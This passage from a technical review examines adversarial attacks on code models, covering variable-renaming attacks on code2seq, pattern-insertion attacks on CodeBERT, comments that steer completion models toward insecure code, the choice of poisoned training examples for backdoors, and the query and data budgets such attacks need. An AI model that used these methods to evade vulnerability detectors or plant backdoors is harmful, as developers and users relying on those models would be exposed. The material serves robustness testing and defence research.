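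GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, succeeded on 63.3 per cent of attempts with the original code. Its average success rate fell to 49.7 per cent after conventional obfuscations and to 36.8 per cent after edits based on real development work. Combining several edits lowered it to 20.0 per cent in the worst case. Across six combinations of models and tools, the average for single edits fell from 32.8 to 20.4 per cent. Edits occasionally helped the agent, and one kind raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent.

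Quadrupling the agent's default budget only partly made up for the edits, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did 19.8 points worse on the edited code than on the original. When the researchers told it which edit they had used, it recovered 25.9 points on the conventional obfuscations but only 3.5 on the natural ones.

These results support the claim that public code is enough, since the edits came from public code changes and the editing model needed no access to the agents' training data. But Zhu and colleagues note that developers of frontier models have trained extensively on public commits. If a model has learned from a large part of public code, an attacker who collects public code may be collecting the victim's training data without knowing it. Public data is then much harder to distinguish from the victim's data than it is when the victim is a small model fine-tuned on one benchmark.

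Tessa and colleagues attacked three methods that are supposed to make language models write secure code. When they rewrote comments and instructions, and in some cases inserted code that never runs, only 3 to 17 per cent of the outputs were both secure and functional. Liu and colleagues altered programming tasks with typos, synonyms and rephrasings. Fine-tuning on such prompts usually reduced the relative loss in performance by around 4 to 6 per cent, but it also lowered the share of tasks solved by around 1 to 3 per cent. Their models had at most seven billion parameters and are well behind current systems.

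Both groups applied fixed kinds of changes and did not use the victim model's answers to search for more damaging ones. Their threat models allow queries, but their attackers learn little from them, so an attacker who searched could do more damage.

An attacker may also search for edits on another model, and a limit on calls to the victim does little to stop this. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, prepared edits on a surrogate model. At least one of five variants hid the vulnerability in 87 per cent of the cases that GPT-4o had correctly flagged and 44 per cent of those that GPT-5-mini had.

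## The case for testing against an attacker who knows only data statistics

Some names occur millions of times in a model's training code and others hardly ever. The model learns more about the common names, so an attacker who knows how often each name occurs can guess which ones will affect the model most. The attacker can do this without knowing the model's parameters or calling it.

On this view, a robustness test should include an attacker who has only these counts. Developers often train code models on public repositories, where anyone can count the names, even if they keep the model itself private. The test also takes little compute, since it needs no gradients or search.

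The main evidence comes from STRATA (Simple TRAined Token Attack), which Springer and colleagues published in 2020 and revised in 2021. STRATA renames one local variable in a Java method to mislead code2seq, which predicts the method's name. One version uses only counts and another uses the model's parameters, so comparing them indicates roughly how much knowing the parameters helps an attacker.

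### Why common names have long vectors

code2seq starts training with a random vector for each subtoken. A training step changes a subtoken's vector only if the subtoken occurs in that step's examples. In Java-large, the rarest subtokens occur fewer than 150 times and the most common more than 100 million times.

Springer and colleagues compared the subtoken vectors before and after training. About 90 per cent had moved by less than 0.05. The rest had moved much further. They belonged to more frequent subtokens and ended up with a notably larger L2 norm, or length.

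Moving a vector could in principle make it shorter. But if a is the starting vector and d is the total change from training, then

‖a + d‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖d‖² + 2a·d

The last term is usually small if d is unrelated to the random starting direction, because two unrelated directions in code2seq's 128 dimensions are nearly at right angles. Adding a vector of length 3 at a right angle to a vector of length 1 gives a vector of length about 3.2.

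The pattern reverses for the most frequent subtokens, such as `get`, `set`, `string` and `void`. Their vectors are short, and Springer and colleagues suggest that these subtokens occur too often to help the model tell methods apart. Word2vec, an older model that learns a vector for each word from the words around it, has a similar effect. *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words* (2015) argues that long vectors belong to words with distinctive contexts, so frequency alone doesn't determine length.

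This could happen because training nudges in unrelated directions mostly cancel out. Suppose training nudges a vector 10,000 times, by 0.001 each time. The vector moves 10 units if all the nudges point the same way, but only about 0.1 units if their directions are unrelated. A subtoken like `get` occurs in methods of every kind, so its nudges may largely cancel.

A ranking by frequency therefore puts some poor choices at the top. Springer and colleagues leave them in because there are so few.

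### How a long vector changes the prediction

For each path between two leaves of the syntax tree, code2seq joins three vectors end to end: a vector p for the path and vectors e₁ and e₂ for the names at its two ends. Alon and colleagues then combine them as follows:

z = tanh(W[p; e₁; e₂])

W is a learned matrix, and tanh maps every entry to a value between −1 and 1. The part of the model that generates the method's name starts from the average of z over all the sampled paths, then computes new weights for the paths for each word it predicts.

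A path might contribute 0.5 to a single entry of z in one method and −0.5 in another. If the variable's name contributes 0.1, the entry is 0.54 in the first method and −0.38 in the second, and the model can easily tell them apart. If the name contributes 3, the entries are 1.00 and 0.99, and the information from the path is almost lost. This can happen in every path that starts or ends at the variable.

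However, the vector's direction matters as well as its length. Replacing a name's vector e with e′ changes the sum inside tanh by W₁(e′ − e), where W₁ is the part of W that multiplies that name. If W₁ shrinks e′ nearly to zero, even a very long vector has little effect. A gradient takes direction into account for the particular program under attack, whereas STRATA ignores direction and uses the same ranked list for every program.

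### The attack

STRATA has three steps:

1. Pick one of the method's local variables at random.
2. Build a new name from subtokens drawn at random from the top n of a ranked list. The white-box version ranks subtokens by the length of their vectors, which it reads from the victim's parameters. The version based on counts ranks them by how often they occur in the victim's training code.
3. Rename the variable throughout the method, provided that the new name doesn't clash with another.

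The attacker makes one edit per program and never checks whether it worked. Springer and colleagues prepared their attack in less than five minutes on a 24-core machine without a GPU, and could then edit 20,000 methods within seconds. The gradient attack by Ramakrishnan and colleagues took several hours on the same machine.

There are three ways to form the new name in step 2:

- "Single" uses one subtoken.
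- "5-diff" joins five subtokens, each drawn separately.
- "5-same" repeats one subtoken five times.

code2seq adds up only the first five subtokens of a name, so repeating a subtoken more than five times gains nothing. The triangle inequality explains why 5-same produces the longest vectors. For any two vectors x and y,

‖x + y‖ ≤ ‖x‖ + ‖y‖

and the two sides are equal when x and y point the same way. Suppose every subtoken on the list has a vector of length 2. A single subtoken gives a name of length 2. Five vectors at right angles to one another add up to a length of about 4.5, and five copies of one vector add up to 10.

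Springer and colleagues accept that 5-same is also the least realistic of the three. Few programmers would repeat the same word five times in a variable name, so a human reviewer would probably notice the edit.

### What each kind of knowledge adds

Springer and colleagues attacked three code2seq models trained on Java-small (about 700,000 examples), Java-medium (4 million) and Java-large (16 million). All the test methods came from Java-small. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 under the 5-same attack, which did the most damage.

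| Training set | No attack | Any subtoken | Frequent subtokens | Subtokens with long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 36.9 | 31.0 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| Java-medium | 56.4 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 37.5 |
| Java-large | 60.8 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 36.0 |

An attacker who draws from all the subtokens needs only the model's vocabulary, and lowers F1 on Java-large by 12.0 points. Using counts to pick frequent subtokens lowers it by another 10.0 points, and using the model's vectors instead of the counts lowers it by a further 2.8. The attacker with counts therefore causes about 89 per cent of the drop in F1 that STRATA causes with the parameters, and the figure for Java-small is also 89 per cent.

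The two figures for Java-medium, which show counts doing better than the model's own vectors, are probably swapped. Springer and colleagues report the same attacks again in tables that compare datasets, and there Java-medium has an F1 of 37.7 with frequent subtokens and 34.9 with long vectors. For the other two models, the repeated figures differ from the originals by at most 0.4 points. Switching the original Java-medium figures brings them within 0.4 points as well, and makes Java-medium fit the pattern of the other models.

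With more realistic names, the counts were worth much less. These are the F1 scores when the new name is a single subtoken:

| Training set | No attack | Any subtoken | Frequent subtokens | Subtokens with long vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 36.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| Java-medium | 56.4 | 54.8 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Java-large | 60.8 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 54.2 |

On Java-large, frequent subtokens did slightly less damage than arbitrary ones. On Java-small, both arbitrary and frequent names raised F1 slightly, which Springer and colleagues take as a sign that this model relies less on variable names. Counts clearly helped the attack only on Java-medium. But with 5-diff, using counts lowered F1 on Java-large from 54.7 to 42.7. So the evidence that counts are valuable comes mostly from names made of five subtokens.

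How much the counts help an attacker also depends on the measure. On Java-large, 5-same changed the model's prediction 77.3 per cent of the time with arbitrary subtokens, 84.5 per cent with frequent subtokens and 86.3 per cent with long vectors. An attacker who knows only the vocabulary therefore changes the prediction nearly as often as one who has the parameters. The gap in F1 is larger because F1 also measures how far the new prediction is from the correct one.

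Word frequency counts mattered most when the attacker wanted a particular word to appear in the prediction. STRATA attempts this by renaming a variable to that word repeated five times. On Java-large, it succeeded 35.6 per cent of the time for words from the list of frequent words and 37.1 per cent for words with long vectors, but only 3.9 per cent for arbitrary words. Some of this difference may arise because the model seldom predicts rare words anyway.

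### Comparison with the gradient attack

Springer and colleagues conclude that STRATA outperforms gradient-based attacks while using less information. Their comparison uses the results Ramakrishnan and colleagues published for code2seq on Java-small.

| Attack | F1 before | F1 after | Share of F1 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, renaming one variable | 41.4 | 38.9 | 93.9% |
| Gradient, inserting a print statement | 41.4 | 31.2 | 75.3% |
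| Gradient, worst of eight kinds of edit | 41.4 | 24.6 | 59.4% |
| STRATA, 5-same, frequent subtokens | 36.9 | 23.1 | 62.6% |
| STRATA, 5-same, long vectors | 36.9 | 21.4 | 58.0% |
| STRATA, single, frequent subtokens | 36.9 | 37.2 | 100.8% |
| STRATA, single, long vectors | 36.9 | 36.2 | 98.1% |

Another version of the STRATA paper gives 74.4 and 77.2 per cent for STRATA in this comparison, which is still far more damage than gradient-based renaming does.

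But the edits differ in size. The gradient attack takes one gradient step and gives the variable a name with a single learned vector, while 5-same adds up five copies of a vector. When STRATA also uses a single subtoken, the gradient attack does more damage. An attacker with gradients could also build names from five subtokens, and would know better which ones to use. The comparison therefore shows only that long names chosen by counts can beat short names chosen by gradients.

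The experiments also differ in other ways. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on a random sample of 150,000 methods with a vocabulary of 15,000 entries, while the Java-small model in the STRATA experiments had 71,766 subtokens. If some of their 20,000 test methods had no local variables, renaming could not have affected those methods, and the 93.9 per cent figure would understate the attack's strength.

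### Training a model to resist STRATA

STRATA also revealed a weakness that a gradient attack had missed. Springer and colleagues tested a code2seq model adversarially trained against the gradient attack and compared it with an ordinary model.

| Model | No attack | Gradient attack | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| After gradient-based training | 36.7 | 34.2 | 24.0 |

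The training cut the damage from the gradient attack from 12.0 points to 2.5, but the damage from STRATA only from 15.1 to 12.7. A tester who ran only the gradient attack would have thought the model fairly robust, which is a good reason to include STRATA even in a test that gives the attacker full access. The result doesn't show that counts contain information that gradients lack, because the model may just not have been trained on names that repeat a word five times.

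Training on STRATA's own edits worked much better. Springer and colleagues used the 1,000 subtokens with the longest vectors to make five edits for each training example with each of the three ways of forming a name. They then trained the Java-small model on these edits for one final epoch. F1 rose from 21.4 to 36.6 under the 5-same attack and from 26.3 to 37.0 under 5-diff. F1 on unedited code rose slightly, from 36.9 to 37.1.

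This result may overstate how robust the model became, because the training and test edits came from the same kind of attack. The model could have learned to ignore those 1,000 subtokens, or to ignore repeated words, and still be vulnerable to other names. A harder test would rerank the subtokens after the extra training and also run a gradient attack on the new model.

### How much the attacker really needs to know

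An attacker using STRATA has to decide how many of the most frequent subtokens to keep. Springer and colleagues tried a range of values for this cutoff, n, and chose the one that gave the lowest F1 on edited test methods.

| Training set | Total subtokens | Best n by frequency | Best n by vector length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-small | 71,766 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Java-medium | 181,125 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
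| Java-large | 180,355 | 10,000 | 6,000 |

To measure F1 for even one value of n, an attacker has to run edited methods through the victim model and compare its predictions with the correct names. An attacker who has only counts can't do this. At 100 calls a day, the annotator from the first section would need about 400 days to try one value on all of the roughly 40,000 test methods. The published results for frequent subtokens therefore apply to an attacker who has counts, query access and labelled examples.

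How much this matters depends on how far a bad guess at n would weaken the attack. If F1 hardly changes near the best value, an attacker could guess n and do almost as well. STRATA draws its subtokens at random from the list, so F1 for a given n is roughly an average over the subtokens on the list. On Java-large, the average is 38.8 for the 10,000 most frequent subtokens and 48.8 for all 180,355, so it must be about 49.4 for the rest. Suppose an attacker doubles the list to 20,000 and the extra subtokens are only as effective as the average of the rest. F1 would then be about 44.1, and the attacker would keep nearly half the benefit of the counts. The extra subtokens are probably more effective than that, because they are more frequent than most of the rest.

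A list that is too short may weaken the attack even less. When Springer and colleagues attacked the Java-large model with 1,800 frequent subtokens from Java-small, F1 was only 1.0 point higher than with the model's own 10,000. So guessing n probably weakens the attack without ruining it. Choosing n on the same methods used for the final scores also makes the attack look stronger than it is, but probably not by much, since the sample is large and n is a single number.

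Choosing the form of the name also takes some knowledge. An attacker who didn't know the model's design would have to find out by trial and error that repeating a word five times works well, which again requires querying the victim model.

### Whether the pattern holds in newer models

Springer and colleagues expected STRATA to work on other models, including models of natural language, where word frequencies vary just as widely. But they later found that on a BiLSTM, which reads a program as a sequence, names with long vectors did no more damage than random names. They suspect that code2seq is vulnerable because it adds subtoken vectors together, but say they "have not yet uncovered the whole story".

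Most code models are now transformers. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether frequent names have longer vectors in a transformer code model, or whether such names make better attacks.

The closest evidence comes from *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), a search for under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but rarely or never occur in its training data. In StarCoder2 15B, a transformer trained on code, Land and Bartolo picked out 968 candidates with short input vectors. They confirmed 128 of them, to which the model gave a probability below 1 per cent even when prompted to repeat the token. They had no token counts for StarCoder2, but they did for OLMo v1.7, a general language model, where the length of a token's vector was strongly correlated with how often the token occurred in training.

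This correlation depends partly on weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. If a token never occurs, its vector keeps shrinking because nothing counteracts the decay. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (2026) found 251 tokens in the language model OLMoE with vectors close to zero, and none of them occurred in a sample of 364 million training tokens. The vectors of all the tokens that did occur had lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. In that model, a short vector is a clear sign that a token is unused, but length may be less helpful for telling common tokens from uncommon ones, which is what STRATA needs.

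Other results are mixed. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) examined OLMo-1B early in its training. The vectors the model uses to produce output were longer for more frequent tokens, up to about 10,000 occurrences, and shorter beyond that, much as in code2seq. But when the model had separate input vectors, their lengths had barely changed from their starting values. A renaming attack works through the input vectors, so the pattern would help an attacker mainly when the model uses the same vectors for input and output.

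*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which frequent tokens had shorter vectors than rare ones. *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) found that squared length rose linearly with the logarithm of frequency for fixed word-sense vectors, but not for word vectors averaged from BERT, an early transformer.

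Even if frequent names have long vectors, the length may not matter in a transformer. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying a vector by five makes essentially no difference to the result. A transformer also reads a word repeated five times as separate tokens and doesn't add their vectors into one, so 5-same would lose the advantage it has on code2seq.

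Counts could still help an attacker in another way, by showing which names are rare. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that frequency information survives LayerNorm, and that several attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide which tokens to focus on, are biased towards rarer tokens. For one head, the rank correlation between this bias and frequency was −0.68. If code models behave the same way, an attacker might do better with rare names than with common ones. In that case, a tester who reused STRATA's ranking would underestimate what an attacker with counts can do.

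## How many examples an attacker needs to rank edits

Springer and colleagues counted names across the victim's whole training set, which for Java-large is 16 million methods. An attacker may have only a small part of that code, or a few thousand programs from somewhere else. The number of examples an attacker needs depends on how the attacker scores the edits.

The least demanding way to rank edits is to count names, which requires only unlabelled code. An attacker can also run the victim model once on each program and fit a simple model to its answers. The most direct method is to try every edit on every program and measure how often each edit works.

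| How the attacker scores edits | Data | Calls to the victim, for n programs and m edits |
|---|---|---|
| Count names | Unlabelled code | None |
| Fit a model of the victim's answers | Unlabelled code | About n |
| Measure each edit's success | Code, usually with labels | About n × m |

Without labels, an attacker can still measure how often an edit changes the victim's answer, but not whether the original answer was right.

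### Counting names

Suppose a subtoken makes up a share p of all subtokens, and the attacker collects N of them. The expected count is Np. If occurrences are independent, the count typically varies by about √(Np), so its relative error is about

1 / √(Np)

A subtoken that makes up 1 in 100,000 should occur about 100 times in 10 million subtokens, give or take 10, which is a relative error of about 10 per cent.

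STRATA needs roughly this level of precision. Its best cutoff on Java-large was the 10,000 most frequent subtokens, so the attacker mainly has to judge whether subtokens near rank 10,000 fall above or below the cutoff. Zipf's law is a rule of thumb that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If it holds here, the subtoken at rank 10,000 makes up about 1 in 127,000 subtokens, and the attacker would see it about 79 times in 10 million subtokens. The 11 per cent error would replace about 450 subtokens on the list with others from just below the cutoff.

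That would hardly weaken the attack. With 5-same, F1 averages 38.8 for subtokens on the list and about 49.4 for the rest, so replacing 450 of the 10,000 listed subtokens with others raises F1 by about 0.5 points at most. With only a million subtokens (20,000 methods, if each contains 50), around 1,400 of the list would be wrong and F1 would rise by about 1.5 points. Knowing the counts lowered F1 by 10 points in that experiment, so the attacker would keep most of the benefit. But with 100,000 subtokens, the one at rank 10,000 has an expected count below 1, and the attacker can't tell it from thousands of others.

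These estimates are optimistic because occurrences aren't independent. A programmer who uses an unusual name once will probably use it again, and so will others on the same project. Suppose every project that uses a subtoken uses it ten times. A sample expected to contain 100 occurrences then gets them from about ten projects, and that number varies by about √10, or 3.2. The relative error is therefore 32 per cent, the same as for a sample one tenth the size with independent occurrences. If a few projects account for most of the uses, the error is larger.

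An attacker should take a little code from many projects rather than a lot from a few. Java-small has hundreds of thousands of training examples but only nine training projects, so it is a poor sample of Java in general. An attacker who holds the victim's entire training set doesn't have this problem, because the attacker's counts come from the same examples the victim learned from.

More code improves the estimate of how often a name appears, but it can't show how much damage the name does or what the best cutoff is.

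### Fitting a model to the victim's answers

Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, used the victim's answers to decide what code to insert. Their attack, GraphCodeAttack, works as follows:

1. Run the victim on a collection of programs, called the probing data, and record its answers.
2. Turn each program into a syntax tree and search for small patterns, such as a comparison inside a loop, that are common among programs with one answer and uncommon among the rest.
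3. Train a decision tree to predict the victim's answer from the patterns that a program contains.
4. In the program under attack, find the statement whose removal lowers the victim's confidence most.
5. Take the patterns that the program lacks and use the decision tree to pick the one most likely to change the answer. A separate language model fills in the names and values. Insert the result next to the chosen statement in a form that never runs.
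6. Run the victim again. Repeat until the answer changes or the attack reaches its limit of 2,000 calls or 100 seconds.

Step 2 needs a measure of how well a pattern separates two classes. Let a₀ and a₁ be the numbers of programs in each class that contain the pattern, and b₀ and b₁ the numbers that don't. The pattern's score is

−(a₀a₁ + b₀b₁)

The expression in brackets counts the pairs of programs, one from each class, that the pattern doesn't distinguish because both contain it or neither does. Suppose the victim model classifies 100 programs as vulnerable and 100 as clean. A pattern found in 60 of the vulnerable programs and 20 of the clean ones scores −(60 × 20 + 40 × 80), or −4,400. A pattern found in half of each group scores −5,000, and one that separates the groups perfectly scores 0.

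A pattern as uneven as 60 against 20 would stand out in a sample of a few hundred programs. Weaker patterns need more data, especially since a search over thousands of patterns will turn up some that look uneven by chance. Even with more data, a pattern may not work when inserted, because the decision tree learns which patterns occur together with an answer, not which ones cause it.

Nguyen and colleagues used each task's whole training set, without the labels, as probing data. These sets contained 21,854 functions for vulnerability detection, 90,102 pairs for clone detection and 528 files for authorship attribution, where the model predicts who wrote a program. Their attacker has all of the victim's training inputs, although they describe the setting as black-box.

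The experiments compared GraphCodeAttack with ALERT and with the version of CARROT, an older attack, that renames variables at random. The attacked models were CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model from 2021 that also uses information about how values pass between variables.

| Task and victim | GraphCodeAttack | CARROT | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 61.2% | 48.5% | 33.7% |
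| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 84.1% | 59.8% | 61.5% |
| Vulnerability, CodeBERT | 77.4% | 62.0% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerability, GraphCodeBERT | 79.9% | 74.6% | 76.9% |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 40.1% | 10.8% | 27.3% |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 5.3% | 10.2% | 8.0% |

GraphCodeAttack had the highest success rate in five of the six cases. It averaged 58.0 per cent, compared with 44.3 for CARROT and 43.5 for ALERT.

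It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the data, because the attacks also differ in the type and size of their edits. GraphCodeAttack inserts code and the other two rename variables, so they choose from different pools of candidate edits. On vulnerability detection with CodeBERT, GraphCodeAttack's insertions averaged 57 per cent of the original program's length, while ALERT changed about 13 per cent of the tokens.

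Another version of CARROT, which inserts dead code at random without probing data, would have been a closer comparison. Nguyen and colleagues left it out because the renaming version works best against transformers. If that was also true of the models they attacked, inserting dead code is not in itself better than renaming, and their attack's lead would have to come from the mined patterns, the language model that fills them in, or how the attack chooses where to insert them. Inserting random patterns with the rest of the attack unchanged would show how much the mined patterns contribute.

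The extra calls to the victim probably matter less. The attacker records the victim's answers for 21,854 functions only once, using one call for each. That averages about 13 extra calls for each of the roughly 1,740 test functions that CodeBERT classifies correctly, and the attack already allows up to 2,000 calls per function.

Some of the results suggest that a smaller collection might be enough. The attack worked well on authorship with only 528 files, about eight per author, and did worst on clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, where it had 90,102 pairs. These tasks are too different for a fair comparison of data sizes, though. The attack also relied largely on a few patterns. In successful attacks on the CodeBERT vulnerability detector, one appeared 86 per cent of the time and another 81 per cent. Patterns that useful might also show up in a small sample.

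The published results are not enough to determine how many examples an attacker needs to rank edits. Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2024, but the revision has no test with less probing data.

### Measuring how often each edit works

An attacker can try every candidate edit on a set of examples instead of guessing from counts or patterns. This suits edits that fit many programs, such as using a particular variable name.

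Let p be an edit's true success rate and p̂ the rate that the attacker measures on n independent examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With m edits, the chance that at least one measurement is off by ε or more is at most m times as large. Mathematicians call this step a union bound. To keep that chance below δ, the attacker needs

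n ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose the attacker has 1,000 edits and wants all the measured rates to be within 5 points of the truth with 95 per cent confidence. Then m = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.05, so the attacker needs about 2,120 examples. Trying every edit on every example takes 2.12 million calls. The edit with the highest measured rate is then at most 10 points worse than the true best, because its measured rate may be up to 5 points too high and the best edit's up to 5 points too low.

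| Edits | Largest error | Examples | Calls to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 1,659 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 points | 530 | 530,000 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 2,120 | 2.12 million |
| 1,000 | 2 points | 13,246 | 13.2 million |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 2,580 | 25.8 million |

Ranking 10,000 edits instead of 1,000 takes only 460 more examples, but about twelve times as many model calls. For this kind of ranking, the number of calls usually limits an attacker more than the amount of data. *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention* (2026) also lists expensive model queries as one of two main problems for black-box attacks.

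Preparing the ranking takes 2.12 million calls. At 100 calls a day, the annotator from the first section would need 58 years to make them. The downloader would pay only for computing time. ALERT would use the same number of calls on about 1,090 programs, at the average of 1,946 calls per program that Du and colleagues measured, but the attacker can use the finished ranking on any number of programs.

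Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, so an attacker often needs far fewer examples. If one edit beats all the others by 30 points, errors of up to 15 points can't change the winner. Setting ε to 0.15 gives 236 examples and 236,000 calls. If the leading edits are only a point or two apart, finding the best one takes many examples, but the attacker loses only a point or two by picking the wrong one.

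The attacker can also test adaptively, by dropping weak edits early. For example:

- Try all 1,000 edits on 50 examples and keep the best 100.
- Try those on 500 new examples and keep the best 10.
- Try those on 2,000 new examples and take the winner.

Adaptive testing in three rounds takes 120,000 calls, about 6 per cent of the original number. An edit that works 40 per cent of the time would succeed on about 20 of the first 50 examples. If most edits work 10 per cent of the time, each of those would succeed on about five, so the better edit is very likely to survive the first round. Adaptive testing doesn't reduce the number of examples needed, since the three rounds together use 2,550 different programs.

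Clustering is a problem here too, because the inequality assumes independent examples. Functions from the same project resemble one another, and an edit may affect them in the same way. The vulnerability dataset that Nguyen and colleagues used comes from only two projects, so an attacker who measured edits on 2,120 of its functions would know less about how those edits work on other software than the calculation suggests.

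### Why the winning edit looks better than it is

The edit with the highest score often scores that high partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 edits all have a true success rate of 20 per cent, and the attacker tries each on 100 examples. Each measured rate will typically be off by about 4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring edit will score around 33 per cent, although it is no better than the others. With 2,120 examples per edit, the highest score would still be nearly 23 per cent.

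In practice the attacker tries all the edits on the same programs, and some programs are easy to attack with any edit. The edits' scores therefore rise and fall together, so luck adds less to the winning edit's score. But that score is still too high on average.

A tester who reports the winning edit's score on the examples used to rank it will overstate how vulnerable the model is, though this may not matter to an attacker. The tester should instead measure the winner on held-out examples, which played no part in choosing it. This takes few model calls because there is only one edit to measure. With m = 1 and the same ε and δ, the formula gives 738 examples and 738 calls. The held-out examples should come from projects that weren't used for ranking. Otherwise, the winner's score may partly reflect the coding conventions of the ranking projects.

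The tester has to treat every other choice the same way, including settings such as STRATA's cutoff. GraphCodeAttack's patterns don't have this problem because Nguyen and colleagues mined them from training inputs and then attacked the test split.

### Ranking comments with four examples

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples than Hoeffding's inequality would require. Their attack, INSEC, adds a short comment above the line a code completion model is about to write, to make the model write insecure code. A comment doesn't change what the program does, so it counts as an edit. However, the attacker wants the model to write code with a particular weakness, whereas in most attacks on classifiers any wrong answer will do.

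Jenko and colleagues covered 16 kinds of weakness and attacked each one separately. For each weakness, they wrote or collected 12 programming tasks: four for finding the comment, four for validation and four for the final test. Their attack, INSEC, keeps a pool of 20 comments. In each round it randomly alters a copy of each comment, scores all 40 and keeps the best 20. To score a comment, it samples 16 completions from the victim model for each of the four tasks used to find the comment and counts how many are insecure. It then selects the comment from the final pool that does best on the four validation tasks.

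INSEC raised the share of insecure completions by around 50 percentage points on the test tasks. Finding a comment for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct cost at most $5.80 per weakness.

Each comment's score is based on 64 completions. If they were independent, the score would have a 95 per cent margin of error of about 17 points. But completions of the same task tend to be alike, and counting only the four tasks as independent gives a margin of 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

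The attack probably works because comments differ so much in their effect. In one experiment, the share of insecure completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct rose from 22 to 73 per cent, which an attacker can notice without a precise measurement. The attacker also starts with good guesses, many of which came from comparing secure and insecure solutions to the four tasks used in the search. On StarCoder-3B, a small open model, these first comments brought the share of insecure completions to 50 per cent before any optimisation. Knowing something about the weakness can therefore replace a lot of ranking data.

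Jenko and colleagues tried pools of 1 to 160 candidate comments, using the same amount of computation for each pool, and a pool of 20 gave the strongest attack. In a larger pool, each comment goes through fewer rounds of improvement.

INSEC's held-out tasks protect against the inflated score a winning edit gets on the tasks used to select it, but there are only four test tasks per weakness. The average over all 16 weaknesses uses 64 tasks and is more reliable than the result for any one weakness. The models Jenko and colleagues attacked are also old, with the GitHub Copilot version dating from June 2024. If such comments affect newer models less, the differences between candidates will be smaller and an attacker will need more examples to rank them.

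An attacker who can make only a few calls to the victim model could also rank comments on another model. Comments that Jenko and colleagues optimised on StarCoder-3B and CodeLlama-7B raised the share of insecure completions from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct to 55 and 59 per cent. Optimising on the victim raised it to 73 per cent, but using another model lets the attacker find the comment without calling the victim.

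### Ranking with a quarter of the victim's data

*Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of data directly, but for a poisoning attack, in which the attacker plants examples in the training data before the developers train the model. Each planted example pairs a trigger, such as a particular piece of dead code, with the answer the attacker wants. If the attack works, the finished model gives that answer whenever its input contains the trigger. The attacker chooses the trigger first and then ranks training examples to decide which ones should carry it, whereas the attacks above rank edits to a finished model's input.

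Lee and colleagues score an example by its effect on a scoring model, which the attacker trains. They add the trigger to the example and record the probability the model assigns to the attacker's answer. Then they hide the trigger, or replace it with something harmless, and record the probability again. The score is the absolute difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. A large difference means that the trigger itself, not the rest of the program, affects the model's answer.

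In the main experiments, the scoring model learned from all of the victim's training data. Lee and colleagues repeated some of these experiments with half and with a quarter of that data. The victim was CodeBERT, and the tasks were vulnerability detection and code repair, where the model rewrites faulty code. One trigger replaced a number with an equivalent expression, and the other inserted dead code. The table gives the attack success rate, which for poisoning is how often the trigger produces the attacker's answer.

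| Task and trigger | Selection | All data | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, number | By score | 67.8% | 70.7% | 78.0% |
| Vulnerability, number | Random | 60.4% | 63.5% | 60.1% |
| Vulnerability, dead code | By score | 93.5% | 86.2% | 95.0% |
| Vulnerability, dead code | Random | 89.6% | 84.5% | 88.4% |
| Repair, number | By score | 73.0% | 64.7% | 64.1% |
| Repair, number | Random | 56.3% | 64.1% | 60.6% |
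| Repair, dead code | By score | 84.8% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Repair, dead code | Random | 57.8% | 74.7% | 81.9% |

Selecting by score beat random selection in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes by very little. In three of the four cases, the attack did better with a quarter of the data than with all of it. Lee and colleagues don't know why the success rate rose from 67.8 to 78.0 per cent in the first case. Chance could account for much of the rise, since they ran each scored setting only three times and the results varied widely between runs. Random selection doesn't use a scoring model, yet its success rate in the last row changed by 24 points.

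So there is no sign that a quarter of the data was too little for a useful ranking. But a quarter of the vulnerability dataset is about 5,460 functions, all from the victim's training set, so the experiment gives little idea of how well an attacker could rank edits with only 50.

Lee and colleagues also found that an older ranking method failed for a reason other than a shortage of data. The method scores each example by how often a model learns it during training and then gets it wrong again. This seldom happened because CodeBERT needs only a few passes through the data. When the trigger was a new identifier name, 96.4 per cent of the candidates scored zero, so the method could rank very few of them.

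An attacker who measures edits through a service that returns only labels can run into the same difficulty. If an edit changes the label 1 per cent of the time, it has an 82 per cent chance of never doing so in 20 examples. Most such edits would tie at zero with edits that never work. More examples or an interface that returns probabilities would separate them.

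## Whether the ranking data must be the victim's own

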